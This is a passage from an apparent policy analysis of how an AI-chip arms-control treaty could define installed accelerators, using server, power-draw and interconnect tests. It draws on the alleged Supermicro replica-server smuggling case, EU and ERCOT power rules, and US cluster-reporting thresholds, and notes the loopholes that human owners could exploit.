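They also suggest random return requests, in which the owner must send a particular chip to a nearby embassy or trade office within, for example, 24 to 48 hours. This works well to check whether a chip is still in the country, but it provides little evidence of installation, because the owner can send a chip from a storeroom as easily as from a server. An installed chip would also have to be removed from its server, so the check itself would change the chip's status under any of the three versions.

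Repairs would do the same on a larger scale. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a country with ten million accelerators would replace 45,000 a year, or more than 120 a day. The treaty would need to let owners swap a failed chip for a spare without a separate notice, as long as they record the change at the next update.

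### Replica servers in a warehouse

All of these checks rely on the assumption that an object with the right shape and serial number is a working server. In March 2026 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment that describes how this assumption can fail. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the charges against the three defendants, who are presumed innocent.

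According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the end user. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without the required licences. Gerut (2026) reported in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* that the manufacturer is Supermicro. Its co-founder is one of the accused, but the company is not a defendant and said it was cooperating with the investigation.

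Auditors would expect to find the servers where the buyer said it was storing them, so the defendants allegedly used thousands of non-working replicas in place of the missing servers. Some stood in a rented warehouse for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, and some of the same replicas later appeared at a warehouse for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Before that inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers and move them onto the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. Citing the indictment, Avellar and Grunewald add that a defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

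A country could use the same scheme to cheat on a cap on installed chips. It could declare 10,000 accelerators as stored, put replicas in the declared warehouse and run the real ones in a secret building. Inspectors would find that the number of boxes and their serial numbers matched the register.

Labels and appearance therefore cannot prove that a working chip is present. Serial numbers still help inspectors choose what to examine and catch honest errors, but someone has to test a sample of the hardware. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors look for signs of tampering on labels, check the identity of the people who meet them and confirm that equipment operates. They consider it a stronger check to power up a chip and verify its identity cryptographically.

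Powering on a server to test it is difficult in a warehouse, where replicas are most useful, because the building may lack the right power supply for an AI server or the coolant that a liquid-cooled tray needs. The treaty could require every declared store to have a test bench, or let inspectors take a sample of servers elsewhere for testing. Once inspectors had confirmed that a server was real, they could put a tamper-evident seal on its crate and check only the seal on later visits. The cameras in the alleged scheme also suggest that continuous recording can catch preparations that a scheduled visit would miss.

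### A server compared with a silo

The chassis version of the test is as simple as New START's containment test, but a server can be moved, unlike a silo, which stays in one known place. Thousands of identical servers can also fit in a warehouse. A real server with eight advanced accelerators costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a convincing replica needs little more than sheet metal, some cheap parts and a label. The replicas in the indictment only had to look like closed boxes.

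New START treated a sealed launch canister as containing a missile. An AI treaty could likewise treat each closed server as containing as many accelerators as its model can hold, which would prevent owners from passing off full servers as empty.

But a rule that treats a server as full of accelerators protects only against owners who understate their count. It helps an owner who wants inspectors to believe that accelerators are in storage when they are running somewhere else. A treaty could apply the rule to servers in computer rooms, where the owner gains by understating the count, and require physical tests for servers in storage.

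### How the three versions perform

Here are the answers to the five questions for each version, assuming a cap on installed chips:

| Question | Chassis | Rack | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider observe it? | Only by opening servers, wherever they are | On a visit, though the contents stay hidden | On a visit to a known site, though the contents stay hidden |
| Does it track usable capacity? | Poorly: counts crated servers | Somewhat better: still counts warehoused racks | Better at declared sites, but misses hidden ones |
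| How fast can the status be reversed? | Minutes for a card | Minutes to hours for a server | Hours for a rack |
| How costly is it to fake? | Cheap, with open frames or replicas | Cheap, with servers on benches or shelves | Cheap if the owner has a hidden site |
| How much does checking it reveal? | Internal design of the server | Number and type of servers | Layout and size of the site |

The rack version works better for newer equipment than for older. An eight-chip H100 server usually has its own power supplies and fans, and it can run on a table. A compute tray from one of Nvidia's current racks gets its power, coolant and fast links from the rack, so it is close to useless elsewhere without special equipment. As more of the world's computing capacity moves into such racks, the rack version will miss fewer working machines. But it will also count more idle ones, because factories ship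 these racks complete.

Under the room version, a breakout could begin with racks stored a short distance from the hall. Other countries would have some chance of noticing thousands of racks arriving from a distant warehouse, because each weighs well over a tonne and moving them would take many lorries, but almost no chance of noticing racks moved from the next room. An owner could even leave racks in a "staging area" next to the hall and run cables through the wall. The boundary should therefore enclose the whole site, with any storage at a minimum distance from the nearest hall.

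Reading serial numbers reveals little beyond the number and type of accelerators. Opening a chassis is more sensitive for companies such as Google that design their own hardware. A complete rack map would also help a thief or saboteur, so inspectors might consult it only on site.

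## Test two: the chip draws power

The server test counts accelerators that cannot run because they have no electricity. A power test would leave them out, and inspectors could apply much of it with a meter, without opening racks. A treaty could word the test in four ways.

Under a *live-circuit version*, an accelerator counts as installed once its server is connected to a powered circuit, even if the server is off. A *rated-power version* adds up the manufacturers' stated maximum power for all the equipment at a site, on or off, and sets the limit in kilowatts. A *measured-draw version* counts an accelerator only while it draws more than a set number of watts. An *energy version* counts an accelerator if it has used more than a set number of kilowatt-hours over a period, such as a month.

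| Situation | Live circuit | Rated power | Measured draw | Energy in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack in its hall, not yet connected | Stored | Installed | Stored | Stored |
| Rack connected, accelerators off | Installed | Installed | Stored | Stored |
| Rack on, no work to do | Installed | Installed | Depends on threshold | Depends on threshold |
| Rack training a model all month | Installed | Installed | Installed | Installed |
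| The same rack, off for one day | Installed | Installed | Stored that day | Installed |

### Idle and full load

To set a threshold, negotiators would need to know how much power an idle accelerator draws. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, measured three types of Nvidia chip. An H100, rated at a maximum of 700 watts, drew 71.8 watts with no program loaded. When a program opened a session on the chip, the draw rose to 121.7 watts, although the chip was still doing no work. Its clock had risen from 345 to 1,980 megahertz and stayed there. Filling most of its memory changed the draw by less than one watt.

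A 100-watt threshold would therefore separate an H100 with a program loaded from one without. It would not work for the older A100. One A100 drew 53.7 watts with nothing loaded and 80 watts with a program loaded, while another idled at 105 watts with a model in memory. Both chips were idle when loaded, but only the second would have exceeded the threshold.

A higher threshold would miss chips that are working. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, ran the same programs on two newer Nvidia chips, the B200 and the B300. The B300 drew 95% of its 1,100-watt rating with one image-recognition model but only 36% with another, probably because it spent much of its time waiting between small pieces of work. If the threshold were half the rating, a chip could run the second model all year and still count as stored. A threshold of a third would count that chip as installed,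 but it is uncomfortably close to the 27% of its rating that Vadari's first A100 drew while idle with a program loaded.

Full-load figures for whole racks are easier to find. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) uses a design power of 120 kilowatts for a rack of 72 GB200 accelerators and 135 kilowatts for the GB300 version. It uses an estimate of 220 kilowatts for Nvidia's next rack, Vera Rubin.

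Even a chip's maximum power draw is partly the owner's choice. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes how Meta planned a 150-megawatt site for GB200 accelerators, which can draw up to 1,200 watts each. Meta set a limit of 960 watts in software so that it could fit more accelerators, then raised the limit to 1,020 watts after measuring the finished site. The manufacturer's maximum is a safer rating for a treaty to use, because an owner could lower a total based on its own limits with a software command and reverse the change whenever it liked.

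### Where to put the meter

Electricity reaches an accelerator through a series of switchboards and power supplies, and inspectors could measure it at any of them:

| Measuring point | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Utility meter | The whole site, including cooling | Leaves out on-site generators |
| Uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the battery system that bridges short power cuts | The computing equipment behind it | Mixes accelerators with other machines |
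| Power panel | A few racks | Cannot separate one rack from its neighbours |
| Rack power supply | One rack | Belongs to the owner |
| Server's management controller | One server or tray | Runs the owner's software |
| Sensor on the chip | One accelerator | Runs the owner's software |

At Meta's site, 60 main switchboards serve about 83,000 accelerators, or roughly 1,400 each. Each downstream panel can carry up to 197.5 kilowatts, enough for four of Meta's 36-accelerator racks. A 1% error at the utility meter would be 1.5 megawatts, which could supply about 1,100 accelerators. A site meter is therefore far too coarse to enforce the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

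Measurements taken nearer the chip are more detailed but harder to trust. When Meta checked its rack power supplies against an oscilloscope and the sensors in its power panels, it found that the power supplies consistently overstated consumption. It now uses the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, which matches the panels well. A treaty that set a threshold in kilowatts per rack would have to specify which statistic to use, since a rack's highest reading in a minute could be above the threshold while the 70th percentile was below it. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) gives an error of about ±5% for the sensors on Nvidia's chips.

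Inspectors would want their own meters. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), meters that engineers can add to existing buildings and protect against tampering will probably sit at the input to a rack or to the whole site. If so, a measured-draw test could not count accelerators individually, and a GB300 rack with half its trays switched off would count as either 72 installed accelerators or none.

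Owners have reason to worry about how often such a meter takes a reading, because frequent readings can reveal what the chips are being used for. The same work cites an experiment in which a very fast probe on an accelerator's supply cables distinguished training from other workloads with 97% accuracy. It also reports that training leaves a visible pattern even in readings taken at the site's power input about ten times a second. An installed-chip test needs far less detail, so the meter could report one total a month, or only whether the draw had crossed the threshold.

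### Nominal and measured figures in EU law

The European Commission's 2024 regulation on data centre reporting uses two of the four versions. Installed IT power demand is a rated-power figure, because it adds up nominal ratings. An operator that cannot calculate this sum may instead report the load that the building can support, if it says that it has done so.

The operator also reports, in kilowatt-hours, the energy that its IT equipment used during the year. It measures this at every UPS that feeds the equipment. A data centre with no UPS can measure at the power distribution units, which are closer to the racks.

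Suppose a data centre has 10 megawatts of equipment for the first half of the year and 20 megawatts for the second, and reports the average, 15 megawatts, as its installed demand. At full power all year, that equipment would use about 131 million kilowatt-hours. If the meters record 52 million, the site used 40% of its maximum. Two-fifths of the racks may have run constantly while the rest were off, or every rack may have run all year at a moderate load. Both are consistent with the two annual figures, but under a cap on installed chips, the site might have a large reserve in the first case and none in the second.

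AI chips normally use much less energy than they would at their maximum rating. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, monitored 756 accelerators at a university for 31 days and found that they used 41.6% of the energy they would have used at that rating. An inspector who estimated the number of chips from their energy use, assuming that each ran at full power, would have counted fewer than half of them.

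A treaty could copy two of the regulation's requirements. Operators must keep a record of their measuring points and devices for at least ten years and must measure the energy from backup generators separately. The Commission's draft annexes of March 2026 would require a separate figure for all non-renewable generation on site, which would help inspectors find electricity that never passes through the utility meter.

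### Approved and observed loads in Texas

Texas has a rule that separates permission to use power from actual use. ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, has a special process for customers with a peak demand of 75 megawatts or more at one site, described in its *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025). Seventy-five megawatts could power about 40,000 GB300 accelerators, before allowing for cooling.

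ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) lists a site that has permission but isn't yet running as "Approved to Energize but Not Operational", and one that ERCOT has seen in full operation as "Observed Energized". Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that in April 2026 the first category held 3.2 gigawatts and the second 5.9. A treaty that counted sites from approval would have included all 9.1 gigawatts, about 50% more than one that counted only sites where the load had been observed.

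ERCOT records each operating site at its highest consumption to date, so a site that once reached 80 megawatts stays at 80 even if it later drops to 20. A treaty could use the same rule. Owners could not then lower their count by switching racks off before an inspection, but they would also get no credit for real reductions unless the treaty had a procedure for certifying them.

### How many accelerators run on 5 megawatts?

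An inspector can estimate the number of chips by dividing the computing equipment's metered power, say 5 megawatts, by the power each chip uses plus its share of the power used by other equipment. For the H100, Vercellino and colleagues cite tests in which an eight-chip server peaked at 8.4 kilowatts, well below its 10.2-kilowatt rating.

| Equipment and activity | Kilowatts per accelerator | Accelerators on 5 MW |
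|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin rack, estimated maximum | 3.06 | 1,640 |
| GB300 rack, design power | 1.88 | 2,670 |
| GB200 rack, design power | 1.67 | 3,000 |
| H100 server, rated maximum | 1.28 | 3,920 |
| H100 server, measured peak | 1.05 | 4,760 |
| H100 server, idle | About 0.36 | 13,900 |

Eight H100s account for 5.6 of the server's 10.2 kilowatts, which leaves 0.575 kilowatts per accelerator for processors, fans and everything else. The last row assumes that this remainder falls by half when the server is idle. Five megawatts would support about 7,700 idle accelerators if it did not fall at all, and 69,600 if it fell to zero.

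In general, if each accelerator with its share of the server uses at most *a* kilowatts and at least *b*, a reading of *P* kilowatts means that the number of accelerators switched on, *N*, lies in the range

*P*/*a* ≤ *N* ≤ *P*/*b*.

By this formula, a site using 5 megawatts could be running between 3,920 and 13,900 H100s. An inspector who doesn't know the type of chip has to allow for any number from 1,640 upwards. The formula also doesn't count accelerators that are switched off, and the site could hold any number of those.

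The right divisor also depends on where the meter is. According to the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, a GB300 chip is rated at 1.4 kilowatts by itself, or about 2.12 kilowatts with its share of the processors, network cards and cooling. A reading of 5 megawatts would mean 3,570 chips at the first figure and 2,360 at the second. Dividing a utility reading by the chip's own rating would therefore overstate the count by about half.

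Meta's planners did the same calculation for their 150-megawatt site. After allowing for networks and supporting equipment, the site could hold 108,000 H100s, or 86,000 GB200s running at 960 watts each, or 74,000 GB200s at 1,200 watts. Meta estimated that the 86,000 GB200s would train models 1.9 times as fast as the 108,000 H100s. A limit in megawatts would therefore become looser with each generation of chips unless the parties kept lowering it.

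### Power accounting

Inspectors can check a declared chip count against a site's power draw, though they can't derive the count from a power reading. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this power accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Inspectors use the type and number of declared chips to calculate how much power the site should draw, then compare that with its actual draw. If the site draws more, it may have undeclared chips.

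A site might declare 30 GB300 racks as installed and ten as stored. At full load, the 30 racks would draw 4.05 megawatts. If a meter on the computing supply reads 4.6 megawatts, the owner has to explain the extra 550 kilowatts, which is enough for four more racks, or 288 accelerators.

A reading of 2.4 megawatts could come from the 30 declared racks running at 60% load. It could also come from all ten "stored" racks running at full load, using 1.35 megawatts, while the 30 declared racks idle at 35 kilowatts each. The less power the declared racks use, the more power hidden racks can draw without making the total look suspicious.

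Inspectors could close most of this gap by also metering the declared racks and subtracting their total from the reading at the supply. The difference should match the known losses plus the power drawn by other equipment, so ten hidden racks would stand out. If inspectors relied on the chips' own sensors instead, a 5% error at full load would be about 200 kilowatts, enough to hide one rack.

Scher and Thiergart warn that the method is difficult to use at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI chips with ordinary servers. Such mixtures are common. At Meta's site, the network between racks takes about 8% of the power, and the planners allowed another 10% of server power for supporting machines. If the meter reading includes cooling, it adds a seasonal error. Meta's cooling sometimes needed more power in summer than the planners had expected.

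Power accounting checks only whether the electricity figures add up, so it is a weak guide to how much computing the owner did. Using measurements on A100s, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that a power record alone cannot rule out hidden work exceeding the machine's entire declared capacity.

### When the reading is misleading

Under the measured-draw version, a new rack counts as installed during its burn-in. This is reasonable, because a rack that can pass a stress test can also train a model. The energy version is slower to respond. A three-day burn-in uses a tenth of the maximum energy a rack could use in a month, so if the threshold were 20%, for example, a rack could pass all its tests and still count as stored.

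*Deliberate waste.* In large training jobs, thousands of accelerators pause together, and the sudden swings in demand can damage electrical equipment. To smooth out these swings, Meta runs dummy calculations that can draw nearly 800 watts per accelerator. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a "power burner" in the chip that keeps drawing power after the work stops, then tapers off. High power draw therefore doesn't prove that a chip is doing useful work. Nobody would gain from faking high draw under a cap on installed chips, but under a limit on reserves, an owner could use dummy calculations to make spare accelerators appear to be in use.

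*Idle time.* During jobs of two hours or more at the university that Lei and colleagues studied, the reserved accelerators had no program loaded and drew little power for 24% of the time, for instance while a model was downloading. For another 15% of the time, they had a program loaded but did almost nothing. A test based on measured power draw would have reclassified many of them several times a day, though nobody had moved or disconnected anything.

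*Power cuts.* In 2024 a fault on a transmission line in Virginia led data centres to drop 1.5 gigawatts of demand within 82 seconds, according to a report by the North American grid reliability body that Vercellino and colleagues cite. Data centres are built to switch to their own supplies when the grid is disturbed, so many of the machines may have kept running while appearing to be off at the utility meter. An owner could also switch supplies on purpose, so the inspectors' meters would have to cover every generator and battery on the site. Scher and Thiergart point out that a government could also generate power covertly on a large scale, since some naval reactors produce more than 100 megawatts of electricity.

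### Switching off before an inspection

Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point. Under the measured-draw version of the test, an owner with an hour's warning of a visit could make thousands of installed accelerators count as stored by switching them off, then switch them back on afterwards. Only a meter that records continuously would detect this.

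Even an honest owner could end up with a large reserve of idle chips. Suppose a treaty lets a country have up to 10,000 accelerators drawing power at once. The country buys 20,000 and runs half of them by day and the other half by night. It stays within the limit and does no more computing than it would by running 10,000 around the clock. But if it abandons the treaty, it can double its capacity in minutes, provided the site has enough electricity for both halves. For a country at its New START limits, the equivalent increase was about 14%, and crews would have had to load missiles into launchers to achieve it.

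New START had no equivalent of a power test, because it counted missiles whether or not they were ready to fire. A chip's power draw can change as fast as a missile's alert status but is easier to observe. A working accelerator turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and Scher and Thiergart expect that satellite thermal imaging could show which data centres are in use.

A negotiator might still want a power test because a chip that draws no power is not computing, whatever its software or its owner's claims. The test is less informative about a chip that does draw power, since an accelerator drawing 500 watts could be training a model, answering questions or running dummy calculations. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an owner could unplug particular chips while the rest of the data centre kept working, and that inspectors could confirm this in person or with cameras. This would be easier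 at sites that keep AI chips apart from other machines, because cutting power to a mixed hall would also stop services unrelated to the treaty.

For this purpose the live-circuit version works best of the four, if the treaty requires more than an open switch. Technicians could remove the connectors that join each rack to its supply, and inspectors could seal the sockets or take the connectors away. To start the racks again, the owner would have to break the seals and send people to every rack. The work might take days in a large hall, and a camera would record it. The test would then depend on a physical state that changes slowly, as New START's did, and inspectors would not need to know what the chips had been doing.

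## Test three: the chip has joined a high-bandwidth interconnect

Under the interconnect test, an accelerator counts as installed when it joins a very fast network. Accelerators normally need such a network to train a large model together, because they have to exchange results many times a minute. A power meter can show that thousands of accelerators are switched on, but not that they can work together.

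A treaty could word this in two ways. Under a *scale-up version*, an accelerator counts once it has joined a scale-up fabric such as NVLink. Under a *scale-out version*, it counts once its server has joined the scale-out network. An accelerator can pass one version and fail the other:

| Situation | Scale-up | Scale-out |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-chip H100 server running by itself | Installed | Stored |
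| The same server in a cluster | Installed | Installed |
| H100 cards without NVLink, in a cluster | Stored | Installed |
| H100s divided among several users, in a cluster | Stored | Installed |
| Server with one accelerator and no fast network | Stored | Stored |

The fourth row describes a standard feature of Nvidia's data centre GPUs that lets an operator divide one GPU into several smaller ones that run independently. Nvidia explains that a divided GPU can't exchange data with other GPUs over NVLink until the operator undoes the division. On the H100 and later models, the links stay active even while the GPU is divided, so an inspector who checked only whether the links were active would wrongly count the GPU as part of the fabric.

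A treaty that sets a minimum speed must also specify where to measure it. *Scalable and Efficient Intra- and Inter-node Interconnection Networks for Post-Exascale Supercomputers* (2025) simulates an Nvidia system of up to 256 accelerators. Each accelerator can send 3,600 gigabits per second to the first layer of switches. The links from that layer to the next carry half as much in total, so each accelerator gets about 1,800 gigabits per second when all of them send data outside their group of eight.

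### How an Nvidia GPU registers with its fabric

NVLink hardware can't join GPUs together until software has configured it. A program called the fabric manager does this. It runs on the server itself in an eight-GPU H100 system, and on one of the switch trays in a 72-GPU rack. Registration goes roughly as follows:

1. The GPU's driver starts. At this point the GPU's registration state is "not started", or "not supported" if it has no fabric of this kind.
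2. The fabric manager works out which GPUs and switches are present and sets up the routes between them. In newer systems, a companion program fills in the switches' routing tables, and the fabric manager handles the GPUs' side.
3. The GPU registers. Its state changes to "in progress" and then to "completed".
4. The GPU can now report two identifiers. The cluster identifier shows which fabric it belongs to, and the clique identifier shows which group of GPUs within that fabric it can exchange data with.

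A GPU that reports "completed" may still have failed to join the interconnect. NVIDIA's *nvmlGpuFabricInfo_t Struct Reference* (2024) lists a separate error status, which software should read only after registration is complete. NVIDIA's *Fabric definitions* adds health warnings, including too few working NVLinks, the wrong chassis serial number, and a lost connection to the fabric manager. A treaty using the scale-up version would therefore need to require a completed registration with no error and specify which warnings matter.

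Before registration is complete, an operator can load the driver, query the GPU, update its firmware and reset it. But on Nvidia's eight-GPU boards, a program that tries to compute on a GPU at this stage normally stops with an error meaning that the system is not ready. Registration is therefore a fairly good sign that a GPU in its usual configuration can do useful work.

But an operator can also choose not to use the fabric. Cloud companies, for example, sometimes assign a single GPU to a customer's virtual machine and disable its NVLinks. That GPU can run programs all year without joining a fabric.

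The work needed for registration depends on who built the server. Nvidia's own DGX servers come with the fabric manager installed, and it starts with the operating system. Other manufacturers build servers around Nvidia's HGX boards, and on these an administrator has to install the fabric manager and turn it on. An HGX server could be powered and fully cabled and still fail the scale-up version of the test because nobody has installed the fabric manager, which takes minutes to fix.

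### Dividing a rack in two

Operators can regroup GPUs without touching any cables. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* shows how to do this on a 72-GPU rack, where all the GPUs start in one default partition. The operator deletes that partition, creates two empty ones and assigns 36 GPUs to each. GPUs in different partitions can't reach each other over NVLink, but partitioning doesn't affect any other network that connects them.

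When the operator then queries the GPUs, they still report their registration as completed and successful, but their clique identifiers don't match the new partitions. Some GPUs still show the deleted partition's number. The identifiers become correct only after the operator resets the GPUs or restarts the trays.

An inspector who relied on the GPUs' own reports could therefore record an arrangement that no longer exists. Checking those reports against the switches' list of partitions would expose the difference. The inspector can match the two lists GPU by GPU because both contain the same identifiers, though one prints them in decimal and the other in hexadecimal. This check protects well against mistakes but less well against fraud, because the owner controls the software that produces both lists.

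Even a list that has not been falsified can confuse an inspector. After the reset in Nvidia's example, one tray shows a different cluster identifier from other trays in the same rack, so counting fabrics by that identifier would have given at least two.

If a treaty counted only fabrics above a certain size, an owner could divide a 72-GPU rack into eighteen partitions of four before an inspection and merge them afterwards. A script could make most of these changes. The owner would lose some computing time, since Nvidia warns that changing partitions disrupts running jobs, but would not have to move any equipment.

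### Systems from other makers

Google wires the chips in its larger TPU systems into blocks of 64 and connects the blocks through optical switches. Software sets the switches to form a "slice", the group of TPUs that will work on a job. Slice membership is similar to Nvidia clique membership, and an operator can change either by command.

Huawei's Ascend accelerators have their own fast links, called HCCS. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the accelerators' software, which includes a library for exchanging data among chips according to how they are wired. A job that uses this library commonly starts from a "rank table", a file that lists the participating servers and chips and their network addresses. An inspector could read the table to see which chips were working together, but it covers only one job, and the next job may use different chips.

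The difference between scale-up and scale-out can also disappear. *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (2026) describes a machine called the Galaxy, which holds 32 accelerators on four trays. Each accelerator has its own Ethernet ports, which connect it directly to its neighbours. The same kind of link connects one machine to the next, so that four machines form a single ring of 16 trays and 128 accelerators. If a treaty defined Ethernet links as scale-out and only other links as scale-up, the Galaxy would have no scale-up fabric, and the links inside a single machine would count as a scale-out network.

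A definition could count an accelerator as connected if it can exchange data with accelerators in another chassis at more than a stated speed. This would avoid the need to name brands or network types. American officials and treaty drafters have proposed several such speeds.

### The American thresholds

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which required anyone with a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power to the US government. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, a cluster had to meet three to be covered:

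- its machines were in a single data centre;
- data centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them "transitively";
- it had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

At the H100's rated speed on 16-bit numbers, the number of H100s needed to reach the limit is

10²⁰ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000.

The same order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of that size, running at its full rated speed, would take about 11.6 days to perform that many.

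However, the order did not specify the length of the numbers, which greatly affects how many chips it takes to reach the threshold. *Isambard-AI* (2024), a description of a British supercomputer, puts the H100's speed at about 4,000 × 10¹² operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At that speed, 25,000 H100s would reach the threshold. This speed depends on "sparsity", a technique that doubles the rated speed by skipping some of the zeros in the data. Without sparsity, it would take about 50,000 H100s.

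Under the Commerce Department's own proposal, published in September 2024, a cluster would have to exceed 10²⁰ operations per second "without sparsity" (Federal Register, 2024). That wording removed one of the two ambiguities, but the proposal still did not specify the bit length of the numbers. It also raised the network threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second (Mayer Brown, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, 2024) and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre.

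Companies would have had to notify the department every quarter and include clusters they planned to acquire within six months. A cluster could therefore become reportable before its first rack arrived. A company that no longer had anything to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters at the time.

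Neither definition is in force now. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code, and three days later ordered a review of everything agencies had done under it. The Commerce Department had not finalized its proposed rule by then, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). In September 2025, however, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) still showed it among the department's rules at the "Final Rule Stage".

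### What "transitively connected" means

Two machines are transitively connected if there is a chain of fast links between them, even if no cable runs directly from one to the other. Suppose a company has four halls in a row, each with 40,000 H100s:

Hall A — 400 Gbit/s — Hall B — 400 Gbit/s — Hall C — 200 Gbit/s — Hall D

Halls A and C have no direct link, but both have a fast link to B, so under the Commerce proposal all three belong to one cluster. Hall D does not, because its only link is slower than 300 gigabits per second. The result under each rule also depends on whether the halls are in one data centre:

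| Rule | Largest cluster | Operations per second | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, halls in one data centre | A, B, C and D | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | Yes |
| Executive order, halls in four data centres | Any one hall | 0.4 × 10²⁰ | No |
| Commerce proposal, wherever the halls are | A, B and C | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | Yes |
| Commerce proposal, link between A and B cut to 300 Gbit/s | B and C | 0.8 × 10²⁰ | No |

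The last row shows how an owner could exploit the rule. Slowing one link to exactly 300 gigabits per second, which does not exceed the threshold, takes 120,000 accelerators out of the reporting requirement, even though all of them could keep running.

Dropping the single-data-centre condition closed a gap. Ardestani and colleagues write that Meta's 150-megawatt site is one part of a planned 1-gigawatt cluster. If the other parts are in separate data centres, a rule applied to each data centre separately would divide the cluster into six or seven pieces. Meta's site would have been reportable on its own even under that rule. Its 83,000 accelerators would reach 10²⁰ operations per second if each were about a fifth faster than an H100, and they are much faster than that.

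The drafters did not specify what the speed refers to. On Isambard-AI, each node holds four accelerators and can send 800 gigabits per second to the rest of the machine, or 200 for each accelerator. A node passes the 300-gigabit test if the threshold applies to the node as a whole, but fails if it applies to each accelerator's share. It is also unclear how the threshold applies to the link between two halls, which may consist of hundreds of separate fibres. If it applied to each fibre, an owner could stay below it by using many slower fibres, with little loss of total speed.

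For the largest training clusters, the exact threshold matters less than these ambiguities. Meta's engineers compared networks that gave each accelerator 400 or 800 gigabits per second, both above the threshold of 300, and chose the faster one because they expected the site to join the larger cluster.

### The covered chip cluster

The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets a far lower limit. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as a group of AI chips whose combined computing speed or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. In numbers, the limit is about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second or 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. The American threshold for speed was more than 6,000 times higher. The chips count as a group if they meet any one of three conditions:

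- they are physically in the same place;
- the total bandwidth between their separate chassis is more than 25 gigabits per second;
- they are networked to perform workloads together.

The drafters' examples include Nvidia's 72-accelerator GB200 rack, a pod of 32 Google TPUs, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and every supercomputer. The CloudMatrix system has 384 Ascend 910C accelerators, each made of two chips joined in one package. Based on the speeds that Xue and colleagues list, the system equals about 294 H100-equivalents, or 18 times the limit.

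Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. They wanted a limit that ordinary people would not break by accident but that would still make illegal training impractically slow. Sixteen H100s at full rated speed would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the point at which the draft prohibits a training run. The same chips could perform 10²² operations, above which a run needs approval, in just over a week.

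The bandwidth condition needs more precise wording. The draft defines it as the sum of the bandwidth between distinct chassis, so 26 office computers with ordinary connections of one gigabit per second could exceed the threshold of 25 gigabits per second, although no two of them have a fast link. The sum also excludes NVLink inside an eight-GPU H100 server, because it never leaves the chassis, but includes NVLink in a 72-GPU rack, because it runs between compute trays, which are separate chassis.

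Under the location condition, 17 H100s in sealed boxes on a warehouse shelf form a covered chip cluster. This suits the draft's aim of monitoring all significant groups of chips, and it supports the argument for having no "installed" category. But a treaty with looser rules for stored chips could not copy the whole definition, because the location condition would count most stored chips as installed. If the treaty kept only the other two conditions, it would have a true interconnect test.

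The draft also leaves "physically co-located" undefined. Its example of three H100 servers "in the same building" suggests that sharing a building is enough, but it is unclear whether chips in two buildings on the same campus, with 16 H100s in each, would count as co-located.

### Training over slower links

The case for an interconnect test depends on large training runs needing fast networks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls high-bandwidth interconnection essential for training frontier systems with current techniques. Since 2023, however, researchers have been developing techniques that need much less bandwidth.

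In conventional training, all the accelerators combine their results after every step. With the newer methods, several groups of accelerators each train their own copy of the model for perhaps hundreds of steps, and only then combine what they have learned. Fast links are still useful within a group, but the links between groups can be slow. Teams have used such methods over ordinary internet connections, with groups on different continents, to train models of ten billion parameters and more. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers that a model learns.)

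A rough calculation shows why this works. At two bytes for each parameter, a ten-billion-parameter model takes up 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. Sending it once takes this long:

| Link | Time to send | Added time if sent after every 10-second step | Added time if sent after every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 Gbit/s | 0.5 seconds | 5% | 0.01% |
| 25 Gbit/s | 6.4 seconds | 64% | 0.1% |
| 1 Gbit/s | 160 seconds | 1,600% | 3% |

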